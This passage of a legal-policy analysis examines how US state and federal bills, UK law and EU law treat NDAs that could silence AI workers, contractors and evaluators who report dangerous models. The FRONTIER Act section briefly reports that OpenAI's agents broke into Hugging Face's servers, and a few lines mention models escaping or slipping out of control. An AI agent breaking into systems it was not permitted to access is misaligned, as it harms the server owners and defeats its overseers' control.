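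Copying subdivision (b) had a larger effect, perhaps by accident. In Illinois, the copied text forbids contracts that prevent disclosures protected under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety as well as violations of law. A covered employee in Illinois who believes in good faith that a model could kill ten people may therefore report the danger to the state despite her NDA, even though it would fall below California's threshold.

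Illinois is weaker on enforcement. Its penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations, don't apply to section 20, and the Act creates no right for employees to sue. An employee sued over her NDA could still rely on section 20 in her defence, and one who suffers retaliation could use the older Whistleblower Act. The Act also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the provisions on those reports are in section 20. Unless legislators correct this, an employee cannot be sure that the exemption protects her report.

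The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) instead forbids frontier developers to have a policy or contract term that allows them to punish employees for protected reports. Few companies would write such a term openly. An ordinary NDA forbids disclosure without mentioning punishment, so a company could argue that the ban doesn't cover it. An employee could answer that suing her for breach punishes her, but under California's wording she wouldn't need to make that argument. Connecticut also left evasion of control out of its definition of catastrophic risk, so a safety researcher who fears loss of control would have to explain what the model might do after escaping, such as carry out a cyberattack.

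New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower protections comparable to California's, according to Morrison Foerster. Employees in New York rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which bans retaliation. LawAI considers section 740 broader than California's general statute because it covers contractors as well as employees and protects reports of a danger to even one person. Section 740 also protects reports of illegal conduct. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so section 740 could protect an employee who reports a missed deadline.

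But New York's section 740 doesn't forbid gag clauses. A product engineer in New York may have better protection against dismissal than one in California, because she can report a serious danger even if no law has been broken. If the company sues her for breaching her NDA, she still has to persuade a judge that public policy outweighs the contract.

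## What would the bills in Congress change?

An AI engineer's right to report a dangerous model depends on the state she works in. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to change that. The most developed proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (AWPA), which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

### Whom and what the AWPA protects

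The AWPA forbids employers to retaliate against people who report certain problems with AI, whether by dismissing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or otherwise discriminating against them. It protects current and former employees and independent contractors, and it applies to any business that pays them, whatever the size of its models. It would therefore cover the product engineer whom SB 53's contract bans leave out.

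One problem she could report is an "AI security vulnerability", which the AWPA defines as a lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology "by theft or other means". The lapse counts even if nobody has stolen anything. Under SB 53, by contrast, the theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in harm, such as death or injury. The AWPA's definition covers only lapses that could let a person acquire the technology, so it fits a badly guarded server better than a model that might escape by itself.

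She could also report an "AI violation", which includes any violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. A breach of SB 53, a state law, would not be enough. It is also an AI violation if a company does not respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or the public's health or safety, even if it has broken no law.

For safety staff, the most valuable part of the bill is its protection for reports about danger. According to Sayidali and colleagues, federal whistleblower law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" for decades, and courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. They consider this standard considerably broader than SB 53's. An engineer who reasonably believed that a model could kill a dozen people would not meet SB 53's threshold but could still qualify for protection under the AWPA.

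Under this wording, however, the engineer has to report a failure to respond to a danger, not just the danger itself. If her model fails a safety test on Monday and she calls a regulator on Tuesday, the company can say it had no time to respond. She needs only a reasonable belief that the company failed to respond appropriately, so an email in which a manager dismissed her warning would help her a great deal. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, and without federal safety standards a judge would have little to measure one against.

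She may report to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law-enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. This removes a doubt that SB 53 leaves about members of Congress. The U.S. Senate text doesn't limit the agencies to federal ones, so a report to California's Attorney General should count. Inside the company, she may go to her supervisor or to anyone she reasonably believes has authority to deal with the misconduct. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

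### Does the AWPA override NDAs?

Sayidali and colleagues write that the bills in Congress "make a company's NDAs unenforceable against a whistleblower". The AWPA doesn't mention NDAs, but Section 3(c) provides that the rights and remedies in the bill "may not be waived or altered" by any contract, policy or condition of employment, including an agreement to arbitrate first. Whether this makes an NDA unenforceable depends on what those rights are.

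Suppose the company releases the model that failed the engineer's test, she reports this to a federal regulator, and the company sues her for breaking her NDA. She would argue that the AWPA gives her a right to make the report safely, and that a court may not enforce an NDA that alters this right by making her pay damages. LawAI reads the similar clause in 18 U.S.C. § 1514A this way. She could also argue that the lawsuit is retaliation, because the AWPA forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment".

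The sponsors' stated purpose would also help her. In announcing the bill, Senator Chris Coons' office blamed AI companies' severance agreements and NDAs for a chilling effect on disclosures to the federal government (*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). It would be odd for a bill aimed at that problem to leave the NDAs in force, although a judge may give a press release little weight.

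The company would answer that the AWPA gives her only a right not to suffer discrimination at work. It would say that her promise of secrecy doesn't waive that right, and that she can still complain to the Department of Labor if the company dismisses her. It would add that a claim for breach of contract doesn't change the terms of her employment. The company could also argue that because section 3(c) names arbitration agreements, its drafters could have named confidentiality agreements if they had meant to include them. She would reply that the word "including" makes arbitration an example.

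The company can also argue that the AWPA protects only a "lawful act" and that breaking an NDA is unlawful. If so, her report loses its protection and section 3(c) has nothing to preserve. This argument is circular because it assumes that the NDA binds her, which is the question in dispute. It would also leave the AWPA protecting very few people in an industry where broad NDAs are common. Most judges would probably read "lawful" as excluding acts such as hacking, but not breaking an NDA.

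The company's argument is stronger if the engineer reveals a trade secret. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't cover her if she gives a regulator technical details of a dangerous but legal model, so the company could call her report unlawful under trade secret law without relying on the NDA. The AWPA would protect reports about such a model, but it doesn't make clear that she may lawfully hand over the evidence.

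A court would therefore have to decide whether the right to report protects against contract claims, and whether a report that breaks an NDA or reveals a trade secret can be lawful. The engineer has the better case on the NDA, at least when she reports to a government agency, because judges have often refused to enforce such clauses on public-policy grounds even without a statute like this one. Supporters of the bill present her protection as settled, but she might need a lawsuit to establish it.

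A private arbitrator, rather than a court, might decide what section 3(c) means. The section prevents the company from forcing her retaliation claim into arbitration, but it doesn't clearly prevent the company from taking its own contract claim there if her employment agreement allows it. The arbitration would probably be confidential.

Congress could settle most of this by adding two sentences to the bill, one saying that no confidentiality agreement applies to a disclosure the AWPA protects and another granting immunity from trade secret claims. Even then, the bill would do little about non-disparagement clauses, which mainly restrict public criticism. Its effect on forfeiture clauses is unclear. Sayidali and colleagues think a court might not treat the cancellation of an employee's shares as retaliation, and they want the bill to list such cancellations explicitly.

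### The amendment to the defence bill

The AWPA went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. LegisLetter's tracking page for the bill, *S. 1792*, showed no further action as of June 2026. In a letter quoted by Capitol Releases, a coalition of groups urging Congress to advance the bill argued that earlier disclosures by AI researchers had often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", and had given policymakers the evidence they needed to act.

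In June 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, Grassley and Coons introduced nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress treats that bill as legislation it must pass, which gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. Sayidali and colleagues also say the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the AWPA already covered independent contractors when Grassley introduced it. If the amendment kept the same waiver clause, it did not resolve the uncertainty about NDAs.

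Submitting an amendment to the defence bill is easy. The Congressional Record (2026) for 23 June lists at least 47 amendments to the Senate's version, each "ordered to lie on the table". This phrase means that a senator has submitted the amendment but the Senate has not yet taken it up. Many such amendments never get a vote.

Neither the AWPA nor the amendment had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

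### The whistleblower section of the Great American AI Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a much broader proposal. It is a discussion draft, which members circulate before formally introducing a bill. The draft, dated 2 June 2026, names Jay Obernolte as its sponsor, joined by Lori Trahan, one of the two Democrats who requested GAO's study of NDAs. It combines Obernolte's two causes, whistleblower protection and federal preemption of state AI laws.

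Section 113 of the draft copies most of the AWPA, including the waiver clause almost word for word, so a company and an engineer could have the same argument about her NDA. The main difference is what she may report. The draft limits an "AI violation" to violations of federal law and rules. It omits the failure to respond to a danger and the AWPA's separate category of security vulnerabilities.

Section 113 may still protect reports of danger through a cross-reference. It also covers "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the statute that protects federal employees, and that statute covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But the statute was written for civil servants, so a company could argue that a private engineer's report cannot be a disclosure under it. The engineer could reply that the cross-reference would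 then have almost no effect in a section about businesses. She may be right, but the cross-reference is an indirect way to protect the reports that matter most in AI safety, which the AWPA protects in a single sentence.

The draft partly makes up for this by creating federal duties that a company could violate. They apply to developers that have passed SB 53's computing threshold and earn more than $50 million in annual revenue. If such a developer discovers a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a law-enforcement agency within 24 hours. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody has been hurt, whereas under SB 53 it counts only if it causes death or injury. An engineer who learned that her company had missed the deadline could report a violation of federal law.

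The U.S. House draft would end these duties three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Section 113 does not expire, so without renewal, the protection against retaliation would outlast many of the rules whose violations employees could report.

The draft would also require the largest developers to hire licensed independent auditors and give them access to staff and records. But Section 113 doesn't list the auditors as permitted recipients. An engineer who told an auditor more than her managers wanted would have to argue that the auditor was "working for the employer". That description fits poorly, because an auditor's licence depends on independence from the industry. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed, says he lost his job over his communication with METR. His case shows why staff might want the law to be clearer about whom they can talk to.

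### The FRONTIER Act

By August 2026, House members were discussing a later bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a committee to debate and amend the bill in September. He also wanted to add language on containing AI systems, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

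In mid-September, a bipartisan group of House members was still demanding immediate action on AI security (Camden, 2026, *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*). The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December.

A containment rule would regulate models, but it could also affect what employees may disclose. If Congress passed such a rule along with the AWPA or section 113, an engineer who found that a test environment was insecure could report it as a violation of federal law, without having to show a substantial and specific danger. She would also have a stronger case for overriding her NDA, and she could use the existing immunity for trade secrets if she reported the violation in confidence.

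### Help that arrives after someone has spoken

Sayidali and colleagues object that the bills don't help a researcher who is still deciding whether to report. Even if section 3(c) makes an NDA unenforceable, she benefits only once the company tries to enforce it against her. Neither the AWPA nor the House draft prohibits companies from putting sweeping gag clauses in their contracts or requires them to tell staff about their rights.

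One proposal is to copy the SEC's Rule 21F-17. Congress could make it unlawful for any AI employer to offer a contract that impedes a protected report, and could let the Department of Labor impose penalties.

The objection is a little too strong. A retaliation ban can encourage people to report before any retaliation happens, by making them less afraid of losing their jobs. A clear waiver clause would also let a lawyer reassure an engineer in advance. The AWPA's clause isn't clear, so her lawyer could only tell her that she would probably win, which may not be enough for someone with millions of dollars in shares.

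SB 53 handles gag clauses better than either bill in Congress because it bans them and requires a notice. The AWPA would protect many more people than SB 53 and would also cover less serious dangers. Congress could combine these strengths, using SB 53's wording for the contract ban.

### Would federal preemption remove California's contract ban?

The AWPA has no clause preempting state law, so SB 53 and other state laws would remain in force. But Section 121 of the House draft would forbid states to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

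The U.S. House draft defines development as a developer's work on a model before deployment, such as training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Section 121 would leave three areas to the states: laws of general applicability, common-law remedies, and rules on what happens during or after a model's deployment. The section would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

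SB 53's ban on gag clauses is hard to classify. California put it in the Labor Code, but a court would look at what the ban does rather than where it is codified. The ban applies only to frontier developers, so it is not a law of general applicability. A company could argue that it specifically regulates AI development, because it covers firms that train very large models and was passed as part of a law on frontier AI.

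California would have the stronger argument. Under the draft, development consists of acts "with respect to an artificial intelligence model", and writing an employment contract isn't such an act. The ban doesn't regulate how a company trains or tests anything, and a company can comply by adding an exception to its NDA. The ban would therefore probably survive, but an employee couldn't be certain until a court ruled.

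Even if the ban survived, it might protect fewer reports. Part of it covers reports that a developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules, and federal preemption would probably suspend some of those rules. The other part covers reports of specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks, and does not depend on those rules.

| State rule | Probable effect of section 121 |
|---|---|
| SB 53's ban on gag clauses, and Illinois's copy of it | Stays in force, though a company could dispute this |
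| SB 53's duty to follow a risk framework | Loses force for work done before a model's release |
| SB 53's duty to publish information when releasing a model | Stays in force, as a rule about deployment |
| California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 | Stay in force, as general laws |
| The public-policy defence to a contract claim | Stays in force, as part of the common law |

New York's protections would be among the safest, precisely because the state never wrote any specifically for AI developers.

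If a court did decide that section 121 displaced the contract ban, developers could use sweeping NDAs for three years without breaking California law. Once the section expired, SB 53's ban would apply to those NDAs too, because it covers old contracts, but that would be too late for a warning about a model released in the meantime.

### One national rule or a federal minimum

The draft's findings describe AI development as a matter of national economic significance that requires "uniform Federal oversight". This argument is strongest for technical rules. A company trains a model once and offers it in every state, so the company cannot easily follow conflicting state rules on training or testing.

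A national rule would also help workers. It would protect engineers in states that have never passed an AI law, and it would give colleagues in San Francisco and New York the same federal rights. At present, those colleagues would need separate legal advice even if they had signed identical contracts.

Congress can protect workers nationally without removing state protections, as it did in the Speak Out Act, which sets only a minimum. State laws on gag clauses seldom conflict, because a company can usually comply with all of them by writing its NDA to meet the strictest. The case for a single national rule is therefore much weaker for whistleblowing than for training and testing models.

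Whistleblower advocates have good reason to resist trading away other state AI laws for federal protection against retaliation. The AWPA would not require that trade and has sponsors in both parties. The draft also offers weaker protection than the AWPA, since it may not cover reports of dangers that break no law. Federal preemption would also stop states from creating new duties for developers, and employees could have reported violations of those duties. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training. Section 121 would almost certainly block a state rule like that because it regulates development directly.

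The argument for accepting the bargain is mostly political. The AWPA has been in committee since May 2025 and may get a vote only as part of a larger package. The timing also helps workers, because section 113 would be permanent while federal preemption would expire after three years. But Congress could renew the preemption, and companies used to a single set of rules would lobby for renewal. Advocates would have a stronger reason to accept if the draft restored the AWPA's protection for reports of danger and banned gag clauses outright.

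## How do the United Kingdom and the European Union treat gag clauses?

British law has overridden some gag clauses in employment contracts since 1999. Section 43J of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* voids a term in an agreement between a worker and their employer to the extent that it "purports to preclude the worker from making a protected disclosure". The section applies "whether a worker's contract or not", so it also covers exit agreements and settlements. Because it expressly covers contracts, it avoids the argument over waivers that the AWPA leaves open in the United States.

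Section 43J sets no penalty for writing or using a void term and doesn't require the employer to tell anyone the term is void, so a broad gag clause can stay in a London researcher's contract.

### What a British worker may disclose

The worker must disclose information, and she must reasonably believe both that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, danger to someone's health or safety, damage to the environment, or the deliberate concealment of any of these.

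Danger to health or safety is the most useful category for AI workers because it doesn't require anyone to have broken a law. The danger can be to "any individual", so it can fall well below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. Future dangers also count if they are likely. A researcher who thinks a model has a 5% chance of helping someone build a weapon might not seem to meet that test. She could argue that the Act requires only that people are likely to be in danger, not that they are likely to be hurt, and that a 5% chance of a massacre is already a danger. A court would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

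British law covers disclosures about breaches of a legal obligation, even if the obligation arises under another country's law. It can therefore cover a disclosure by a London researcher who reasonably believes that her employer has broken SB 53.

A disclosure doesn't qualify if the worker commits an offence by making it, for example by revealing official secrets. This could matter to researchers who work on military contracts.

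### Whom she may tell

The conditions become stricter as the information goes further from the company. A worker can tell her employer, or a lawyer she is asking for advice, without meeting any further test. If the employer's procedure authorises her to report to an outside body, reporting to that body counts as telling the employer. An AI company could use this rule to protect staff who raise concerns with an evaluator such as METR.

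She can also go to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator that the government has designated for particular matters. She must reasonably believe that her concern falls within those matters and that what she discloses is substantially true.

Telling a journalist is harder. She must again reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, and she must not be acting for personal gain. She must also meet at least one of these conditions:

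- She has already disclosed substantially the same information to her employer or a prescribed person.
- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she tells either of them.
- No prescribed person covers the problem, and she reasonably believes that telling her employer would probably lead to the concealment or destruction of evidence.

Finally, going to the press must be reasonable in all the circumstances. These include who receives the disclosure, how serious the problem is and how the employer responded to any earlier report. A court must also consider whether the disclosure breaches a duty of confidentiality that the employer owes to someone else, such as a military customer. The worker's own NDA is not among the listed factors.

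If the problem is "of an exceptionally serious nature", a worker need not meet any of the three listed conditions, though going to the press must still be reasonable. Good evidence that a model could cause mass casualties should meet this standard, but a single failed test might not.

The whistleblowing charity Protect warns in *43J: A Protection against NDAs* that section 43J is "not a magic bullet". Protect also says whistleblowing law is generally much less likely to protect someone who goes to the media.

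### What a lifetime ban on criticism still forbids

Section 43J can still help a researcher who signed Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism and has since left the company, because the Act's definition of a worker includes people whose employment has ended.

| What she wants to say | To whom | Does section 43J free her to say it? |
|---|---|---|
| The company released a model that had failed a test for bioweapons risk. | A regulator prescribed for that danger | Yes, if her beliefs are reasonable |
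| The same | A newspaper, after her managers ignored her report | Probably, if going to the press was reasonable |
| The same | A newspaper, without meeting any of the three conditions | Only if the problem is exceptionally serious and going to the press was reasonable |
| The company made false safety statements that broke SB 53. | California's Attorney General | Possibly, but she would almost certainly have to meet the same conditions as for the press |
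| A model sold to an army often mistakes civilians for soldiers. | A newspaper | Possibly, but not if revealing it is a crime |
| Selling AI to armies is immoral. | Anyone | No, because this is a moral opinion |
| The company's latest research paper is poor. | Anyone | No, unless the flaw points to a danger or another listed wrong |

Section 43J voids the ban only as far as it blocks a protected disclosure, so the researcher would have to keep facts separate from opinions, which is difficult in an interview. She may be free to reveal that the model failed its test, but if she adds that Google's executives are reckless, the company could argue that the ban still covers that remark. The section works much better for a written report to a regulator than for public debate.

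### New limits on NDAs about crime and harassment

Parliament has recently gone further for harassment and discrimination. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* explains that the 2025 Act voids any agreement that stops a worker from making allegations or disclosures about either, including about how the employer responded. The government consulted from April to July 2026 on which agreements to exempt. Crossland expected the rule to take effect sometime in 2027 and said it would not apply to existing agreements.

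In November 2026 the government brought the start date forward to January. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (2026), new NDAs between workers and employers will not be able to silence people who experience or witness harassment at work. Victims of crime will have "complete freedom over who they speak to", including the media, even if they have signed an NDA. The government promised to set out plans in 2027 for people outside the workplace rules, including freelancers and fans.

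Layla Moran, a Liberal Democrat MP, had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, for these changes a week earlier. In *NDAs must never be used to silence victims* (2026), she called his response remarkably quick but cautioned that the commitment still had to be carried out.

None of these changes covers AI safety. A researcher who signs a new NDA will be able to tell a newspaper at once if she sees a colleague being harassed, but she will still have to meet the conditions in the 1996 Act before telling it that she saw a model fail a safety test.

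Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, called for a broader ban that would help AI insiders too. She wrote a critical memoir about the company, now called Meta, after promising in a severance agreement not to disparage it. In her lawsuit against Meta, she says the company is seeking $50,000 for each alleged breach, Fortune (2026) reports, and an interim arbitration ruling prevents her from discussing the book.

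Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026) summarises The Guardian's account of Wynn-Williams's Orwell lecture in London that November. She welcomed Burnham's announcement but said it would leave many people who have important information silenced. "Make it retrospective, ban NDAs, allow people to speak," she said. She argued that the public relies on AI insiders for warnings about the industry's "most dangerous product" while courts enforce the contracts that silence those insiders.

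Her demand to make the new rules retrospective would free people who signed harassment NDAs years ago, but it would do little for AI safety, because section 43J already applies to old contracts. Her demand for a general ban on NDAs would help AI workers much more, but taken literally it would also stop companies from using contracts to protect ordinary trade secrets. A narrower reform would extend the subjects that workers may discuss with anyone to include serious danger to the public. Parliament would then have to decide how to treat technical details that could help someone misuse a model.

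### The EU's Whistleblower Directive

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that each EU member state must write into its own law. A researcher in Paris therefore relies on French law, which may protect her more than the directive requires but not less.

Under Article 21 of the EU Whistleblower Directive, a whistleblower who breaks an NDA "shall not incur liability of any kind" for the disclosure if she reports in accordance with the directive and has reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach the directive covers. The protection expressly extends to claims over defamation, copyright and trade secrets, and she can rely on her report to ask a court to dismiss the case. The US immunity for trade secrets, by contrast, doesn't mention claims for breach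 of contract.

The same article also covers taking documents, which has caused trouble for American whistleblowers. A worker is not liable for acquiring or accessing the information she reports unless doing so was itself a crime. This would help an engineer who copied the log of a failed test and gave it to a regulator. It would do much less for someone who copied files in bulk, as Mary Cafasso did, and reported only a small part of them.

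Article 24 also bars any agreement, policy or condition of employment from waiving or limiting these rights, and it specifically rules out pre-dispute arbitration agreements. Its wording is close to the AWPA's, but its effect on NDAs is clearer because the rights it preserves include freedom from liability for breaking an NDA.

Member states must also penalise anyone who hinders or tries to hinder reporting, or who brings vexatious proceedings against a whistleblower. Depending on each country's law, the penalty for hindering could apply to a company that merely puts a gag clause in its contracts, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 can.

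Besides employees, the directive protects former workers, self-employed people, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and those working under contractors or suppliers. It also protects job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment, people who help the whistleblower to report, and colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation.

In the EU, a worker can report to the authorities without telling her employer first. Before going public, she must normally have reported to an authority and received no appropriate response within three months, or six in justified cases. Telling only her managers is not enough to let her go public, though in Britain it could be.

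Three months is too long to wait if a company plans to release a dangerous model next week. The directive lets her go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She may also do so if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

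The directive's main limitation is that it covers only breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety, consumer protection and network security. "Breaches" include conduct that defeats the purpose of those rules, even if it technically complies with them. The directive doesn't cover a danger that involves no such breach, however serious it is.

### Article 87 of the AI Act

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, partly closes this gap by applying the directive to reports of infringements of the Act. Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026, when enforcement of the Act began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

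The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most widely used AI models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. For the first eight months, people who used it took a legal risk. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that the law did not yet protect workers from retaliation for breaking an NDA by reporting a potential breach of the Act. A report might still have qualified for protection if the reported conduct also broke an older law, such as one on product safety. Protection may still be uneven because some member states may be slow to apply the directive to the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

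The channel is open to people with a professional connection to a provider that the AI Office supervises. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can write in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions while remaining anonymous. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that they should receive confirmation within seven working days and learn within 14 whether the office can handle the case. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, describes a separate complaints tool for consumers, companies and public-interest groups.

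In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act but did not change Article 87. The amendments still affect what workers can report, because they postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. Those duties now begin in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until then, a worker who finds that a high-risk system does not meet them generally has no infringement to report. The amendments did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

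The amendments also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Staff who work on those products can therefore use the Office's channel too.

Article 2(8), which the legal archive ETO AGORA reproduces, leaves a more serious gap for safety researchers. It excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. If an unreleased model fails a safety test, the company may not have infringed the Act. The researcher would have a better case if the company were about to release the model without meeting its duties, because the directive also covers breaches that are "very likely to occur". She can be wrong about where the exclusion ends, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe the directive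 covered her report.

### Does the override depend on the recipient or the subject?

All the laws that could override an AI worker's NDA depend to some extent on both what she discloses and whom she tells. American laws generally protect disclosures only to a fixed list of recipients that leaves out the press. British and EU law let her tell anyone if she meets certain conditions, but EU law covers fewer subjects than British law.

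| Law | What the disclosure must concern | Can it cover telling the press? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's main contract ban | Catastrophic risks, or breaches of SB 53's transparency rules | No |
| AWPA (not yet law) | Breaches of federal law, failures to respond to serious dangers, or security lapses | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Possible securities violations | No |
| UK section 43J | Danger to anyone, breaches of any country's law, and other listed wrongs | Yes, on conditions |
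| EU directive with Article 87 | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Yes, on conditions |
| US Speak Out Act | Sexual harassment or assault | Yes |
| UK rules from January 2027 | Crime against the speaker, or workplace harassment | Yes |

Suppose an AI company has broken no law but has released a model that could kill ten people, and its managers have ignored a safety researcher's warning. In San Francisco, SB 53 would not override her NDA, even for a report to the Attorney General, because the danger is too small. In Paris, the EU directive would not help her either, though French law might go further. In London, she could take her evidence to a regulator prescribed for that kind of danger or, if going to the press was reasonable, to a journalist.

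## Do the protections reach vendors, contractors and outside testers?

Many of the people who discover that an AI model is dangerous don't work for the company that built it. Developers hire freelancers to attack their models, buy training data from suppliers and send unreleased models to evaluation firms. Academics test released models through ordinary accounts, and businesses find faults when they build products on those models. All of them accept contracts that can restrict what they say.

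Whistleblower law often doesn't cover vendors, contractors and outside testers because it regulates employment. It prohibits employers from retaliating against workers by dismissing or demoting them, but an AI company can retaliate against an outsider by closing their account or choosing a different tester next time. Some of the contracts also bind whole firms, which cannot be employees.

Two existing rules extend beyond employees. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 protected J.P. Morgan's clients, but it covers only reports about securities. The public-policy defence applies to contracts of every kind, though its results are hard to predict.

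### Contractors and data workers

Suppose a self-employed red-teamer, someone who attacks a model to find out what harm it can do, spends three months testing for a developer in San Francisco. Her consulting contract forbids her to disclose anything non-public to any third party. She finds that the model will help a user plan a mass poisoning. When she later learns that the company released it without fixing the problem, she wants to tell the state.

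SB 53 and section 1102.5 cover only employees, so neither protects contractors. LawAI considers this a serious gap because frontier companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, and sometimes for management. It suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee. This would be harder for a tester hired for three months.

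The AWPA would cover her as an independent contractor. The U.S. Senate text forbids a company from discriminating against a contractor in the terms of her work because of her report. Its waiver clause also mentions conditions of such work, so she would have the same arguments against her NDA as an employee would. Two whistleblower lawyers say in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that the bill would override NDAs, though its wording leaves room for dispute. She would also have trouble proving retaliation, because a company can let a contractor's agreement run out, whereas it would have to dismiss an employee. She would have to show that the company would otherwise have hired her again.

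A data worker, who writes, labels or rates the examples that developers use to train models, is in a weaker position. She often works for a supplier rather than the developer. Her NDA is then with the supplier, and it may forbid her even to name the client. She might notice that the rating instructions reward a model for giving dangerous medical advice, or that the training data includes private medical records.

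SB 53's contract bans don't help her, because they bind only frontier developers and the supplier she works for has not trained a frontier model. The AWPA would help in part, because it defines an employer as whoever pays a person for work and so would bar the supplier from punishing her for reporting the danger to a regulator. But the AI company doesn't pay her, so it is probably not her employer under the bill. If the company told the supplier to take her off the project, or dropped the supplier, she would have no clear claim against the company.

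Under the same definition, the AWPA may not protect a data worker who emails the AI company's safety team about a problem, even though that team is the most able to fix it. The bill protects internal reports only if they go to people at the worker's employer, and she works for a supplier, not the AI company.

Congress could close both gaps by barring companies from retaliating against anyone whose work they benefit from, whoever pays her, and by protecting reports made to those companies. The EU's Whistleblower Directive already covers people who work under contractors and suppliers. Even then, the law might not protect the many data workers who live outside the United States, because American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the country unless Congress says otherwise.

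### Evaluation firms

An evaluation firm such as METR usually needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. In return, it accepts an NDA between the two organisations, and the terms rarely become public. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that it had worked under an NDA, and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR said it had not needed such approval for its other published reports.

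A developer has good reason to check a draft for secrets. A right to approve the whole report is much broader and could let the developer delay or soften an unwelcome conclusion. Nothing in METR's note suggests that OpenAI did so, but readers cannot tell what a report would have said if it hadn't needed approval.

A testing firm might need to disclose that a developer released a model that had failed the firm's tests, or to correct the developer's account of the firm's work. If a developer announces that outside experts found no serious risk when they did find one, those experts are best placed to contradict the claim but may have agreed not to.

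American whistleblower law gives the firm almost no protection. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation, either for reporting a danger or for taking part in a government investigation. The AWPA protects "covered individuals", including independent contractors. A firm could argue that it is an independent contractor, but "individual" normally means a human being. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act is also for individuals.

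The firm's staff would have more protection than the firm itself. An evaluator who reported a danger to a regulator could bring a claim under the AWPA if her employer punished her for it. But the developer could still sue the firm for breaching its NDA, and that risk could make the firm less willing to support her.

The Great American AI Act would instead make evaluation a legal duty. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors, who would send their reports to the director of a federal AI standards centre. Developers could impose confidentiality requirements only if they are "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information". If a developer significantly limited what an auditor could see, the auditor would have to describe the limit in its report.

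Auditors would also have a statutory duty to report certain problems. An auditor that decides an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid would have to tell the director within seven days. If a developer's failure to comply with the audit rules poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor would have to refer the matter to the Attorney General, also within seven days. A contract that forbade either report would conflict directly with the statute, so a judge could easily decide not to enforce it.

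The draft has gaps even for licensed auditors. It gives them immunity from claims over losses caused by a catastrophe, but doesn't mention claims for breach of contract. It exempts their reports from public records requests, so the public may never learn what they found. The developer hires its own auditor, so it could replace a critical one with a more agreeable one. The duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, and they would not cover a firm that tested a model under a voluntary agreement.

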